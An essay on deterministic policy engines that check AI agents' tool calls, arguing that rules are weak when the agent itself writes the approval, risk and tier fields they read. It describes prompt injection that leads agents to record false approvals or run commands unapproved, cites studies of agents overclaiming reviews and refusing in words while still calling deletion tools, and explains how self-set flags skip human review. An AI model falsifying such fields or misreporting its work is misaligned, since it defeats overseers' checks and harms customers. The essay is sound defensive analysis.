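# Deterministic guardrails for AI agents when the agent writes the inputs that the rules check

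## How a rule engine checks an agent's tool calls

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools, together with the program that runs it. Agents answer customers, change bookings, edit code and move money. To limit what an agent can do, many developers place a policy engine between it and its tools. A policy engine is ordinary software that applies fixed rules to a proposed action, then allows it, denies it or asks a person. The same input always gets the same verdict. However, the agent itself writes much of that input, such as the amount of a payment, the purpose of an action or a statement that the customer has agreed.

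### From the model's output to the tool

A language model only produces text. To let it act, a developer supplies a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema that defines which arguments the tool takes. The model can then write a tool call, a structured request that names one tool and gives values for its arguments. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model emits the request, the developer's program (or, for some tools, Anthropic's servers) runs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. The model reads the result and writes either another call or a final answer.

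Take a customer-service agent at an online shop. A customer writes that a coffee machine arrived broken. The model looks up the order and writes this call:

```
issue_refund(
    order_id          = "12345",
    amount            = 450,
    customer_tier     = "gold",
    customer_approved = true,
    risk              = "low",
    reason            = "damaged"
)
```

*Think Before You Act* (2026), a study of checks before execution, points out that many agent programs would run the call immediately. A program with a policy engine sends the call to the engine first. The engine collects its policy inputs, meaning all the values its rules read, whoever supplied them. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing division, illustrates this process for its engine, AgentCore Policy, with a refund of the same size. The software takes the user's identity from the login token and the action from the tool's name.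 It copies the arguments, an order number and an amount, into a record called the context, then runs the rules on all of these values.

If the verdict is allow, the program runs the tool, which transfers the money. If the verdict is deny, the program doesn't run the tool. The agent may then receive an explanation, as it does with *Cedar Authorization*, a component of the Strands Agents toolkit, and can change its plan. If the verdict is to ask a person, the call waits for their answer.

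### Why the rules are in code

A developer could instead write the same rules into the prompt and tell the model to follow them. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested this approach in *Reason Less, Verify More*, using the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers. The agent reads the airline's policy as a document, but the tools do not enforce it. For example, the cancellation tool cancels any reservation that exists, even when the fare rules forbid it. gpt-4o-mini succeeded in 29.6% of runs. In 78% of the observed failures, the database ended up wrong even though no tool had raised an error.

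Adding four gates then raised success to 42.0%. Each gate is a small function that reads the proposed call and the booking database before any change is made, then passes or rejects the call. A repeat with new random seeds gave almost exactly the same gain. Nearly all of the gain came from the gate on cancellations, whose 161 rejections were all correct. Another gate was right only 5% of the time, which shows that a rule can be enforced reliably in code and still be wrong.

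These figures overstate the problem for current models. With gpt-5.2, the same gates fired in 43 of 250 runs and raised success from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the experiment was run only once and the confidence interval for the gain reaches almost to zero. The checks in *Think Before You Act*, which combine code with a small model that answers fixed questions, sent back only 0.08 proposals per run to Claude Opus 4.6 on the airline tasks. The comparison is loose because the two sets of gates differ, but a developer who worried only about forgetful models could reasonably expect to need gates less as models improve.

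An attacker can also try to make an agent act for them through prompt injection, which means planting text in material the agent will read. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction to approve the application inside a CV. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix the flaw, because a language model does not keep commands apart from data as a database can, but receives both as one run of text and predicts what comes next. David C therefore advises developers to constrain the system's actions with deterministic safeguards outside the model.

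Bhattarai and Vu (2026) argue in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* that if a system tells instructions from data by content alone, training can lower the rate of successful attacks but cannot guarantee that it is zero. An attacker who controls some of the content can imitate whatever marks an instruction. Their theorem shows only that the attacker's chance of success is above zero, so the risk to a particular product could be small. Models are also getting harder to fool. Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model to date on an external benchmark of indirect prompt injection. But an attacker may be able to try many times, and a refund limit in code applies no matter how often the model is fooled.

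In Bhattarai and Vu's design, the model proposes an action, a checker without a language model decides whether to allow it, and a trusted adapter executes it. Planted text can change what the model sends to the checker, but it cannot change the checker's code, however persuasive it is. Bhattarai and Vu limit their claim to authorization, meaning that forbidden actions do not run, so a user with permission to send email can still send something harmful.

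"Deterministic" has a narrow meaning here. A policy engine computes a function, which *Agentao* (2026), the description of a program for running agents, writes as

D : T × A × Σ × P → {ALLOW, PROMPT, DENY}

where T stands for the tools, A for the possible arguments, Σ for the state of the running system and P for the policy in force. PROMPT means ask a person. Fix the tool, the arguments, the state and the policy, and only one verdict is possible. AWS, in *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, makes the same promise for Cedar, the open-source rule language behind its engine: identical requests always get the same decision. The clock counts as part of the request, since a rule with a 90-day limit can allow a refund today and deny it tomorrow.

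A rule engine applies a rule consistently even if the rule is wrong. The worked example in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* starts from a requirement that refunds be "$500 or less", but its rule allows only amounts below $500, so the engine will always refuse a refund of exactly $500.

### A policy for refunds

A short policy for the shop's agent could look like this:

```
Unless a rule below matches: DENY

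DENY issue_refund if
    amount <= 0 or amount > 500

ASK A PERSON about issue_refund if
    risk = "high"

ALLOW issue_refund if
    customer_approved = true
    and reason is "damaged", "not delivered" or "wrong item"
    and (amount <= 100 or customer_tier = "gold")

If several rules match, DENY beats ASK A PERSON,
and ASK A PERSON beats ALLOW.
```

The top line sets default deny, which means the engine allows an action only if a rule expressly permits it. If the rule writer forgets a tool, the engine refuses every call to it. AWS's *Policy authoring guide* notes that an engine with no policies denies everything. If the engine allowed calls by default, the rule writer would have to foresee every harmful one. The closing lines settle conflicts between rules. Similarly, in Cedar, one matching prohibition overrides any number of permissions, regardless of the rules' order. AWS has proved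 by automated reasoning that Cedar's decision procedure has these properties.

The call for order 12345 passes. The amount is within bounds, the risk is low, the customer has approved, damage is an accepted reason, and a gold customer may receive more than 100. If the customer were "standard" instead of "gold", the permission would not match and the engine would deny the call by default. If the risk were "high" instead of "low", the engine would send the call to a person.

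The agent wrote all six arguments in the tool call. The tool uses the order number to find the payment, then refunds the amount to the card used for the payment. It ignores the other four arguments, which are there for the rules to check.

| Field | Where the agent gets the value | Does the tool act on it? | What a false value changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| order_id | The customer's message or an order search | Yes | The money goes to the buyer of a different order. The verdict stays the same, because no rule reads this field. |
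| amount | Its own reading of the order and the complaint | Yes | The customer receives a different sum. The rules check that same sum, so the verdict may change too. |
| customer_tier | An account record, or the customer's word | No | A standard customer gets the gold limit. |
| customer_approved | Its own reading of the conversation | No | The refund goes ahead although the customer never agreed to it. |
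| risk | Its own judgement | No | Nobody reviews a refund that a person should have seen. |
| reason | Its summary of the complaint | No | A change of mind passes as damage. |

The order number and the amount are operative arguments. The tool acts on them, so changing one changes the call's effect, meaning what the call changes or discloses when it runs. The tier, the approval, the risk label and the reason are asserted facts. Only the rules use them, so a false value changes the verdict but not the effect of the call if it runs.

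An agent can't easily get around a limit on an operative argument. If it writes 50 to stay under the limit, the tool pays 50, as long as the program runs the same call that the engine checked. This policy prevents any single call from paying out more than 500, whatever the agent believes or intends, but it would still allow a refund of 450 on an order that cost 45, or a refund on a stranger's order. The field customer_approved doesn't constrain the outcome in this way. If the agent writes "true", the check passes, and the tool pays the same 450 whether or not the customer agreed.

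The tool's code, not the field's name, determines which kind a field is. If the shop's tool added a bonus for gold customers, customer_tier would become operative. A rule can also use facts that don't come from the agent. In an example discount rule from AWS, the customer's tier comes from the login token, where the model cannot alter it, while the order quantity comes from the model's tool call.

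Policies can easily end up relying on facts that the agent asserts. Another of AWS's sample rules forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date, and according to the accompanying text, the engine will always deny them. The rule takes the current time from the system but the order date from the arguments of the call, which the agent writes. The engine is therefore only guaranteed to deny a refund when the order date stated in the call is more than 90 days old.

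### How the inputs go wrong

An agent can write a false value by mistake. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that was booking flights on a website. It clicked through without taking the page snapshots it needed and stated that it could see the reservation details. It then created two real calendar events that listed the flights as "confirmed", though the booking was incomplete. A rule that required a confirmed booking before any calendar entry would have allowed both events if it relied on the agent's report of the booking status.

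Customers also supply false values, and an agent can pass them on in good faith. Reddy and colleagues count acting on an unverified user claim among the violations that produce no error. In the shop, a customer who falsely claims gold status is checked as a gold customer if the agent copies the claim into customer_tier.

With prompt injection, the error benefits an attacker. Planted text might steer the agent towards a different order or a larger amount, in which case the numerical limits still apply. It might also lead the agent to record an approval that nobody gave, and the rule meant to stop the refund would then allow it. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) observe in *SoK*, a survey of agent security, that a compromised or hallucinating agent keeps whatever access it had before.

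A model may also misdescribe its own actions when there is no attacker and it has the correct information. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files and compared each final report with the log of what the agent had opened. The agent had not looked at every file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete reviews, the agent misleadingly claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. The test does not require judging intent, because the contradicting evidence was already in the agent's context.

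Agents also misreport their own actions in ordinary use. Such misreporting accounts for 10.3% of the user reports in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures in delegated work. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) examined 20,574 real coding sessions, and Smyth and colleagues cite its finding that inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of the episodes in which agent and developer were at odds. All these figures concern what agents tell people about their work. They do not measure how often an agent puts a false approval or risk label into a tool call, which could be higher or lower.

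Cedar's security documentation tells developers to ensure that potential attackers cannot modify the data used for authorization decisions. The agent writes every argument that the refund policy's rules check, and an attacker can influence the agent. Which of the engine's guarantees still hold when the inputs are mistaken, misleading or planted, and what does it take to obtain those inputs some other way?

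## What a deterministic check guarantees, and about what

A policy engine's guarantee concerns descriptions of actions. If an action a runs, its description d(a), meaning everything the agent wrote about it, lies in R, the set of descriptions that the rules permit:

a runs ⇒ d(a) ∈ R

Running a in state s of the world has an effect E(a, s), which the operator wants to lie in S, the set of acceptable effects. Whether a payment is acceptable can depend on circumstances such as whether the customer agreed to it, so E(a, s) has to record those circumstances as well as the sum paid. The shop wants no refund to run unless the customer has approved it, but its engine guarantees only that no refund runs unless the agent has written customer_approved = true.

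### From permitted descriptions to acceptable effects

Let γ(d) be the set of effects that the rule writer understands a description d to denote. For example, the description "refund of 450 on order 12345 with the customer's approval" denotes payments of 450 on that order to a customer who agreed. Four conditions connect the engine's guarantee to the operator's aim.

| Condition | In symbols | How it could fail in the shop |
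|---|---|---|
| Every action passes the check. | a runs ⇒ the engine allowed some call c | The agent also holds a key to the payment provider's own interface and pays without calling issue_refund. |
| The checked call is the one that runs. | c = a | The program changes the amount after the engine has allowed the call. |
| The effect falls within what the description denotes. | E(a, s) ∈ γ(d(a)) | The agent writes that the customer agreed, but the customer did not. |
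| Everything that R denotes is acceptable. | γ(r) ⊆ S for every r in R | The rules permit a refund of 450 on an order that cost 45. |

Suppose a runs. Every action passes the check, and the checked call is the one that runs, so the engine allowed a. Hence d(a) is in R. The effect E(a, s) lies in γ(d(a)), which lies inside S because d(a) is a permitted description. Therefore E(a, s) is in S. If any of the four conditions fails, the effect may still be acceptable, but the engine no longer guarantees it.

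The false approval breaks the condition on descriptions. The rule writer could avoid this by assuming that the approval field means nothing, so that the description covers both approved and unapproved refunds. The description would then cover the effect, but the rules would permit refunds that the shop does not accept, which moves the problem to the last row of the table.

A better rule over the same fields can't solve this either. Suppose one customer agreed to a refund and another did not, but the agent writes identical values for both. A deterministic engine returns the same result for identical inputs, so it must allow both refunds or refuse both. To separate the two cases, it needs another input that differs between them, such as a record of the customer's own click.

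The condition on descriptions resembles one in abstract interpretation, a method for analysing a program without running it. The analyser replaces exact values with over-approximations, which are descriptions that cover every value that could occur and may include others. If it has established only that a whole number x lies between 0 and 10, it can conclude that x² lies between 0 and 100. That range includes 50, which is not the square of any whole number, so the analyser may warn of an error that can never happen.

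An action's description must likewise over-approximate its effect. It can be vague, as long as it covers the actual effect. A vague description may force the operator to refuse useful actions, but it doesn't reduce safety. If the engine can establish only that a call runs some script, the description covers everything a script could do, and a careful operator has to refuse the call. A more precise description lets the engine safely allow more, but only if it is accurate. A description can be too narrow even when each field is correct. If the refund tool also emails the customer's order history to the address on file, a rule writer who treats the call as only a payment has overlooked a disclosure.

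The tool acts on the operative arguments, which largely keeps that part of the description accurate, but nothing similar ensures that an asserted fact is true.

### A small error rate over many attempts

An agent that usually describes its actions correctly may seem good enough. Suppose that the shop's agent proposes 100 harmful refunds, each of which a person should stop. Each should carry the label risk = "high", which sends it to a person. But 1% of the time the agent writes "low" instead, and the other rules then let the refund through. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 refunds get the right label is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance that at least one gets through is

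1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

even though the engine applies its rules correctly all 100 times.

Only harmful proposals count towards the 100, so if one call in 1,000 is harmful, the agent will make about 100,000 calls before reaching it. The label also stops 99 harmful refunds out of 100 on average. That is well worth having when each refund costs the shop a few hundred dollars, but much less reassuring when a single harmful action could ruin the business. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% would lower the chance of at least one failure in 100 harmful proposals to about 10%, but over 1,000 harmful proposals the chance would again be 63%.

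Real errors are unlikely to be independent. If a single misreading caused all of them, so that the agent mislabelled either every refund or none, the chance of a failure would be only 1%, but a failure would let all 100 refunds through. An attacker who finds wording that produces a false label can reuse it, so the error rate on that attacker's requests could be far higher than the average.

### What the Command Gate theorem proves

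Bhattarai and Vu prove a version of the engine's guarantee. They start from what they call a Finite Action Calculus,

F = (A, T, P, σ)

where A is a finite set of action types, T a type system for their parameters and P a set of policy predicates. The function σ takes an action type, its parameters and the context, and returns allow or deny. The model can propose only actions from A, such as reading a document or sending an email, and never writes a raw call to a privileged tool. A component called the Command Gate evaluates σ for each proposal. If the verdict is allow, an adapter translates the action into a tool call.

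According to Bhattarai and Vu's theorem, no sequence of model outputs can cause the execution of an action outside A, or of an action for which σ(a, params, ctx) = deny. The theorem assumes a correct implementation of σ, by which they mean one that is deterministic, uses no language model and provides complete mediation, so that no action takes effect without passing the check. The conclusion follows almost immediately, because if every action goes through the gate and the gate runs only what σ allows, nothing that σ denies can run. The result is useful because it holds even if an attacker fully controls the model.

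But the theorem takes the parameters as given, and the model writes them. If σ denies a refund when customer_approved = false, an attacker who controls the model can make it write "true" instead. The type system doesn't prevent this, because it can check that the field holds true or false but not that the value is correct.

Their example policies rely partly on better inputs. One forbids the agent to email content labeled CONFIDENTIAL. Trusted software attaches the label and the model cannot remove it, so the gate blocks an email containing a secret key even if planted text has led the model to try sending it. But the policy makes an exception for content that has gone through an action called Declassify, which the model can propose. The protection is therefore only as strong as the conditions that σ places on declassification. Another policy requires a step confirmed by the user before an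 agent that has just read untrusted material can open confidential files. That step protects the files if it comes from the user's own click, but if the model could produce it, the gate would be relying on another fact asserted by the model.

The guarantee also depends on the software around σ. Bhattarai and Vu list the parts that the operator has to trust: a parser, the policy engine, the component that assigns and checks labels, the tool adapters and an audit log. If an adapter translated an allowed action into the wrong tool call, the call that ran would not be the one that was checked. Bhattarai and Vu propose targets for future tests. No forbidden call should run, the gate should wrongly block fewer than 5% of actions on ordinary tasks, and the typical decision should take less than 50 milliseconds. They report no measurements against these targets.

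They also concede that gates are hard to design, because no procedure can decide for every possible action whether it is safe. They leave it to people to write policies that permit only acceptable effects.

### A guarantee relative to the encoded policy

Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, prove a similar result and are more explicit about the inputs. Their gate, designed for companies' internal agents, admits an action only if it satisfies every encoded requirement, such as those on authorization, data, budget and approval, and its estimated risk is below a ceiling. They prove that the gate admits no action that fails a requirement, and refuses no action that satisfies them all and stays below the ceiling. Both results follow directly from the definition of an admissible action. They note that the gate is as permissive as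 the encoded policy allows, but that the theorem doesn't show the policy to be complete.

They then separate errors in the facts from errors in the decision. Let c be the true context of an action and ĉ the context that the gate receives. Then

Pr(unsafe action allowed) ≤ Pr(ĉ ≠ c) + Pr(unsafe action allowed | ĉ = c)

The first term on the right is the chance that the gate has the wrong facts. The second is the chance that it allows an unsafe action even though its facts are right. A correct gate with a complete policy reduces the second term to zero but does not change the first.

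Tripathi and colleagues tested their gate on 1,936 actions, of which 842 violated the policy. The gate intervened in 798 of the violations (94.8%), by denying the action, asking a person or redirecting the agent. A simpler gate, which checked only the user's role and a list of permitted tools, intervened in 565 (67.1%). Their gate interfered with 46 of the 1,094 safe actions, compared with 23 for the simpler gate, and the share of tasks completed fell from 90.7% to 86.9%.

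The paper attributes all 44 missed violations to wrong context, such as mislabelled documents, missing risk tags and out-of-date records about services. The gate did worst on attempts to escape a sandbox or reach the network, missing 9 of 43 because its classification of commands was incomplete. If the gate missed each violation independently at the overall rate of 5.2%, an agent would have an even chance of getting at least one through in about 13 attempts.

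The attribution deserves some caution because the authors built the test cases themselves and name one main cause for each type of violation, not for each miss. One of the causes could also count as a weak rule, since seven attempts to plant false material in an agent's memory got past a filter that looked for exact matches. Still, many of the wrong facts came from document labels, tool metadata and service records, so taking a fact from somewhere other than the agent doesn't by itself make it correct.

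### The reference monitor

The idea of a small checker that a program cannot bypass is more than fifty years old. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the findings of a panel that the US Air Force had asked how people with different security clearances could share a computer when any of them might write a hostile program. The panel recommended building systems around a reference monitor, which compares every attempt by a program to use data, another program or a device with a list of what that program's user may do. The list can be pictured as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and the permitted operations in the cells.

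Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

- It must be tamper-proof, since a program that could alter the checker could grant itself anything.
- It must always be invoked. If some programs can run without it, those programs become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same standards.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody has grounds for certifying that it works in every case.

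The study applied these requirements to GCOS III, an operating system for a large Honeywell computer. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But when a program needed to read or write a file, it called on the operating system, which did most of its work with that confinement switched off, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system could not serve as the checker either, because it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. The same reasoning applies to an agent's tools. A refund tool usually holds its own credentials for the payment system, so the engine checks the call to the tool but not anything the tool does beyond that call.

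The requirement that the monitor always be invoked means that every action must be checked. The other two requirements give the operator reason to believe that the verdicts follow the rules. None of the three concerns the accuracy of a description. This mattered little for the hardware of the time, because the monitor checked the address that a program was about to use. A program that asked for location 5000 got location 5000, and it had no separate field in which to state its purpose.

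*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) explains how such hardware works. A special register holds the lowest address that the running program may use and the length of its area, and extra circuitry checks every memory reference against these two numbers. If any program could load the register with any value, there would be no protection. The processor therefore has a bit that is on only when a trusted supervisor program is running, and the circuitry allows changes to the register only when that bit is on. An agent that fills in customer_tier = "gold" is like a program that loads its own register, because the agent has set the limit that the rule applies, even if the rule that reads the field is flawless.

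The same paper contains the classic statement of complete mediation, the principle that a system must check every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder draw two consequences that matter for agents. The system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, and designers should be sceptical of proposals to save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, since the authority may have changed. For example, a customer who agreed to a refund on Monday may have withdrawn the request by Tuesday.

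"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" recommends mechanisms that need two keys, so that no single accident or deception is enough to open them. This works when separate people or programs hold the keys. Two policy engines in a row do not meet that requirement if both read the same customer_approved field, written by the agent, because one false value can make both allow the action.

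Even in the 1970s, checks on requests could fail because of the values they read. In the second volume of the study, Anderson describes an operating system that trusted certain values because of where they were stored. A user's program could get a value of its own choosing into the trusted place. Every check on the parameters passed, and the program took control of the machine. Anderson also warns that the checking mechanism is a device for containing programs as they run, not a model of secure computing. It relies on other parts of the system to identify users and to record correctly what each may do. Saltzer and Schroeder add that a narrow focus on mechanisms that are logically impossible to defeat may create false confidence in the system as a whole.

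Smith (2012) found in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* that least privilege and separation of privilege had become standard practice, while simplicity and complete mediation had "failed to thrive".

### Limits on a sequence of actions

Suppose the shop caps each refund at $100, and the agent makes ten refunds of $100 to the same customer. Every call satisfies the rule and every amount is accurate, but the customer receives $1,000. If the shop wanted to limit its loss from any one customer to $300, it cannot do so with a rule that checks each call separately.

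A rule with memory can. In 2000, Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which policies a monitor can enforce if it watches a program's steps and halts the program before a forbidden one. He describes such monitors as automata, which are simple machines that change state as they read each step. His example forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The automaton starts in a state where both operations are possible. When the program reads a file, it moves to a second state, in which there is no valid move for sending a message. A limit on total refunds works in the same way, with a running total as the state:

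```
total = 0 for each customer at the start

ALLOW issue_refund if
    amount > 0
    and amount <= 100
    and total + amount <= 300
After each refund: total = total + amount
```

The first three refunds of $100 pass and the fourth does not. The engine has to keep the total where the agent cannot write to it and work out for itself which customer each refund belongs to, for instance from the order record. If the agent named the customer in a field that only the rule reads, it could start a new total by entering a new name.

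Parallel actions create a further difficulty. Suppose that the total stands at $200 and two copies of the agent each propose a refund of $100. If the engine checks both before it records either, both pass and the total reaches $400. Tripathi and colleagues deal with the same problem when an agent divides work among other agents. Capping each helper at the amount left in the budget isn't enough, because several helpers could each receive the whole remainder. They require instead that

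b_own + b_1 + … + b_n ≤ B_remaining

where b_own is what the first agent keeps and b_1 to b_n are the sums set aside for its n helpers. The software must also set each sum aside in a single indivisible step, so that no two helpers can claim the same money.

Even a monitor with memory cannot enforce every policy. Schneider shows that it can enforce only safety properties, which state that some bad thing never happens. The monitor must be able to judge each run without comparing it to other possible runs. A violation must show up after a finite number of steps, and nothing later can undo it. Access control fits this description because the bad thing is a forbidden operation, and the monitor can stop the program just before it.

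A requirement that the shop eventually send a receipt for every refund is not a safety property. The receipt could always be sent later, so no finite part of a run violates the requirement. Adding a one-day deadline would make it a safety property, because the violation would then happen at a definite time. Even then, the engine couldn't ensure that the shop sends a receipt just by refusing tool calls. It would need a way to send one itself.

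Rules about the flow of information fail for another reason. Whether an email reveals something from a customer's file depends on whether the agent would have written a different email if the file's contents had been different. A monitor can't determine this from a single run. Designers can instead use a stricter policy that the monitor can enforce, such as Schneider's ban on sending messages after reading a file. The stricter policy rules out every bad run, but it may also rule out harmless ones. Under Schneider's ban, an agent that had read one customer's file could never email anyone again, even to confirm a delivery date.

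## Risk labels and stated intent written by the agent

The shop's policy sends a refund to a person for review if the agent labels it risk = "high". Coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a developer's computer, have used similar labels. A fixed list of safe commands cannot cover everything a developer might run, but a model can judge whether an unfamiliar command deletes anything. Relying on that judgment, however, lets the model decide which of its own actions a person reviews.

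### Flags that the model sets on its own commands

Cline is a coding agent that more than 11 million developers have installed. According to *Auto Approve*, a page of Cline's user documentation, the model considers each command and its arguments and then sets a flag, requires_approval, rather than Cline checking the command against a fixed list of permitted ones. A user who turns on "Execute safe commands" then sees a prompt only for commands that the model has flagged. The page lists running tests as commonly safe, and deleting files or installing packages as commonly needing approval, but calls these "examples, not guarantees".

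With that setting on, the rule amounts to this:

```
ALLOW run_command if requires_approval = false
ASK A PERSON about run_command if requires_approval = true
```

The agent sets the flag, so a wrong "false" removes the approval prompt without changing what the command does. Planted text that influences the model could affect both the flag and the command. Mindgard's *Cline Bot AI Coding Agent Code Execution via Prompt Injection* (2025), a security company's advisory, reports in general terms that instructions planted in a project's files could lead Cline to run unsafe commands without approval.

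It is unclear whether Cline still works this way. In 2026 the company rebuilt the program that runs the agent, and by 23 August it had fully switched its VS Code extension to the new engine. Cline's *Permission Handling*, the developer documentation for that engine, describes no flag from the model. The developer decides for each tool whether it runs automatically or waits for a person, and a tool that the developer leaves out runs automatically, which is the opposite of default deny. Yet the user documentation still described requires_approval in late November 2026, and Cline's *Deprecations*, a list of features that the company is phasing out, does not include it. The user documentation may be out of date, because the same passage appears word for word in Cline's *Auto Approve & YOLO Mode*, a version of the page from before the switch.

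Antigravity, Google's coding environment, had a similar parameter. A user's bug report from February, *"Always Proceed" Terminal Command Setting Has No Effect* (2026), describes a field named SafeToAutoRun in the schema of the tool that runs commands. The model set it to true or false, but Antigravity asked the user to approve every command, even with the setting "Always Proceed". The user searched two of the application's program files, found no mention of SafeToAutoRun and concluded that the application never read it. The search does not prove this, because one of the files did not contain the name of the command tool either, so another component may have handled both. Support replied only that engineers were investigating.

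If the user was right, the flag did no harm, because a person had to approve everything, but it also saved nobody any work. Antigravity's later settings rely on the user's choices. A forum answer in *Antigravity Turbo Mode Broken*, from July 2026 or earlier, tells users to choose a security mode, a setting for terminal commands and lists of exceptions. Agentpedia, an independent guide, describes three terminal settings, none of which depends on a flag from the model. It says Google now lists them as "previous permission settings". "Request Review" asks about every command not on the user's allow list. "Always Proceed" runs every command not on the deny list. "Proceed in Sandbox" runs commands freely inside an isolated environment and asks about anything outside it.

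A label from the agent can do more damage when it overrides another check. *Shell Integration*, the manual page of a tool that lets agents run commands, describes software that blocks potentially destructive commands until the agent repeats the call with `acknowledge_risk: true`. This gives the model a second chance to notice a careless mistake, but it does little against a model misled by planted text, which can acknowledge the risk and run the command. By contrast, according to IBM's *Auto approving actions*, the company's coding assistant, Bob, needs a person's confirmation to run a command with a high-risk pattern, even if the user has put the program on the list of allowed commands.

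### Labels that the tool's server writes

A tool's author can also describe it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to tool servers, the programs that supply their tools. Since March 2025, servers have been able to attach annotations to each tool. The MCP project's blog lists four annotations that describe a tool's behaviour, along with the default that the client (the program on the agent's side) should assume if the server omits one.

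| Annotation | What "true" means | Value if missing |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool does not modify its environment. | false |
| destructiveHint | Its changes may destroy something, not only add to it. | true |
| idempotentHint | The client can safely repeat a call with the same arguments. | false |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside parties, such as websites. | true |

Missing annotations default to the worst case, so a tool without any counts as one that may destroy data. The specification also tells clients to treat all annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

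An agent does not write these annotations when it calls a tool, so a sentence planted in a customer's email can't relabel a destructive tool as read-only. But a dishonest server can mark a tool as read-only even if the tool deletes files. Annotations are also less precise than a flag on each command, because they describe the tool rather than the individual call. The shop's refund tool would have the same annotations for a refund of 5 as for one of 450.

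When MCP's developers discussed the proposal, MCP co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use a flag it could not trust. Another participant, Basil Hosmer, wanted clients to ignore everything an untrusted server declared. In the end, the specification called every annotation a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it. The blog offers a useful test for new proposals: if an annotation is valuable only when it is true, it should be a contract that the authorization layer or the runtime enforces, not a hint.

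If an unknown server wrongly declares a tool destructive, the user sees an unnecessary prompt, but if it wrongly declares the tool read-only, the user may miss a necessary one. The default values are cautious, so a client that follows Hosmer's advice loses convenience but no protection. According to the blog, however, most clients trust any server the user has chosen to install.

Cline shows users when a tool is annotated as read-only but doesn't use the annotation to decide whether the tool needs approval. Releasebot's *Cline Release Notes* (2026) records that since November Cline has shown a "read-only" badge on tools that their servers declare read-only. A single switch still controls automatic approval for all MCP tools.

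### Whether agents do what they state

A developer might trust an agent's labels more if the agent's statements usually matched its actions. Two studies from the summer of 2026 measured how often they match, and their results were very different.

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, gave seven models tools for reading files, writing files and running Python code. One user request was to delete a patient's record "just for fun". DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 refused in words but used the tools anyway. In one logged run, the agent called the request unethical and illegal, read the database file several times, then tried to run code that would remove the record. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 refused and did not use the tools. Mistral 7B neither refused nor took any unsafe action.

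These results come from one run per model, and all seven models are old. The scoring was also strict. Any tool call on this task counted as a failure to comply, so an agent that refused and then only looked at the file would have counted as contradicting itself. The study, which Yu and colleagues describe as a pilot, shows that a refusal in the text doesn't by itself stop the program from running the model's next tool call, but it can't be used to estimate how often current agents refuse and then make a tool call anyway.

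One proposed supervisor would block tool calls that contradict the agent's earlier statements. In a replay of the failed runs, the detection code flagged every unsafe call before anything changed. However, that code came from the program that had scored the runs, so it might do worse on failures it had not already graded.

In Wang (2026), *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, the measured gap between a model's stated decision and its move depended mostly on how the researcher read the statement. Language models played Texas Hold'em poker against each other. In one condition, each model reasoned in prose, wrote its decision on a labelled line and then sent its move to the game. One parser took the last phrase such as "should raise" from the prose, while another read the labelled line.

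| Model | Contradictions, from phrases in the prose | Contradictions, from the labelled line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% (95% interval 20.7–33.1) | 0.7% (0.4–1.2) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% (18.0–26.6) | 1.8% (0.9–3.5) |

The first parser caused most of the apparent contradictions. A response such as "I could call here, but raising is stronger" mentions two moves, and the parser often picked the wrong one. It also found no decision in about half of Haiku's responses and a quarter of Flash-Lite's, although at least 95% of each model's responses had a readable labelled line. A third model, DeepSeek-Reasoner, contradicted its labelled decision in 1.4% of cases, but only 62% of its responses included a labelled decision.

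The studies don't necessarily conflict. Wang's players announced a legal move and made it immediately, whereas Yu and colleagues looked for a refusal that the agent abandoned several steps later. Wang's result is a good reason for a policy engine to collect statements in fixed fields instead of searching prose.

Even perfect agreement between an agent's stated intent and its actions would not show that its risk labels are correct. "I will call" is about the agent's next action, which the agent controls, while the label risk = "low" is about the consequences of a refund. An agent can write "low", issue the refund and be consistent, even if the customer is committing fraud.

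Wang's poker data contain a closer parallel to a risk label. In a separate experiment, Haiku had to write down its equity, roughly its chance of winning the hand, before it chose a move. In 31.2% of decisions, its estimate differed from the value in a computer simulation by more than 0.15. Haiku almost always made the move it had announced, but it was often far off about the facts on which that move depended.

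An agent could also misapply a rule when moving from the facts to a decision. Haiku restated a rule to raise if its equity exceeded the pot odds, a measure of the price of staying in the hand, by more than 0.05. In one hand it put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167, which required a raise, but it announced that it would call. Comparing the announcement with the move would not reveal this error. Such misapplications made up 33.4% of Haiku's errors that Wang could classify, but only 8.4% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's.

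When Haiku misapplied the rule, it was nearly always too cautious (99.5% of errors). Telling it to apply the rule mechanically roughly halved these errors, from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions. A bias towards caution would be welcome in a risk label, but one model's errors in poker are weak evidence of how it would label refunds.

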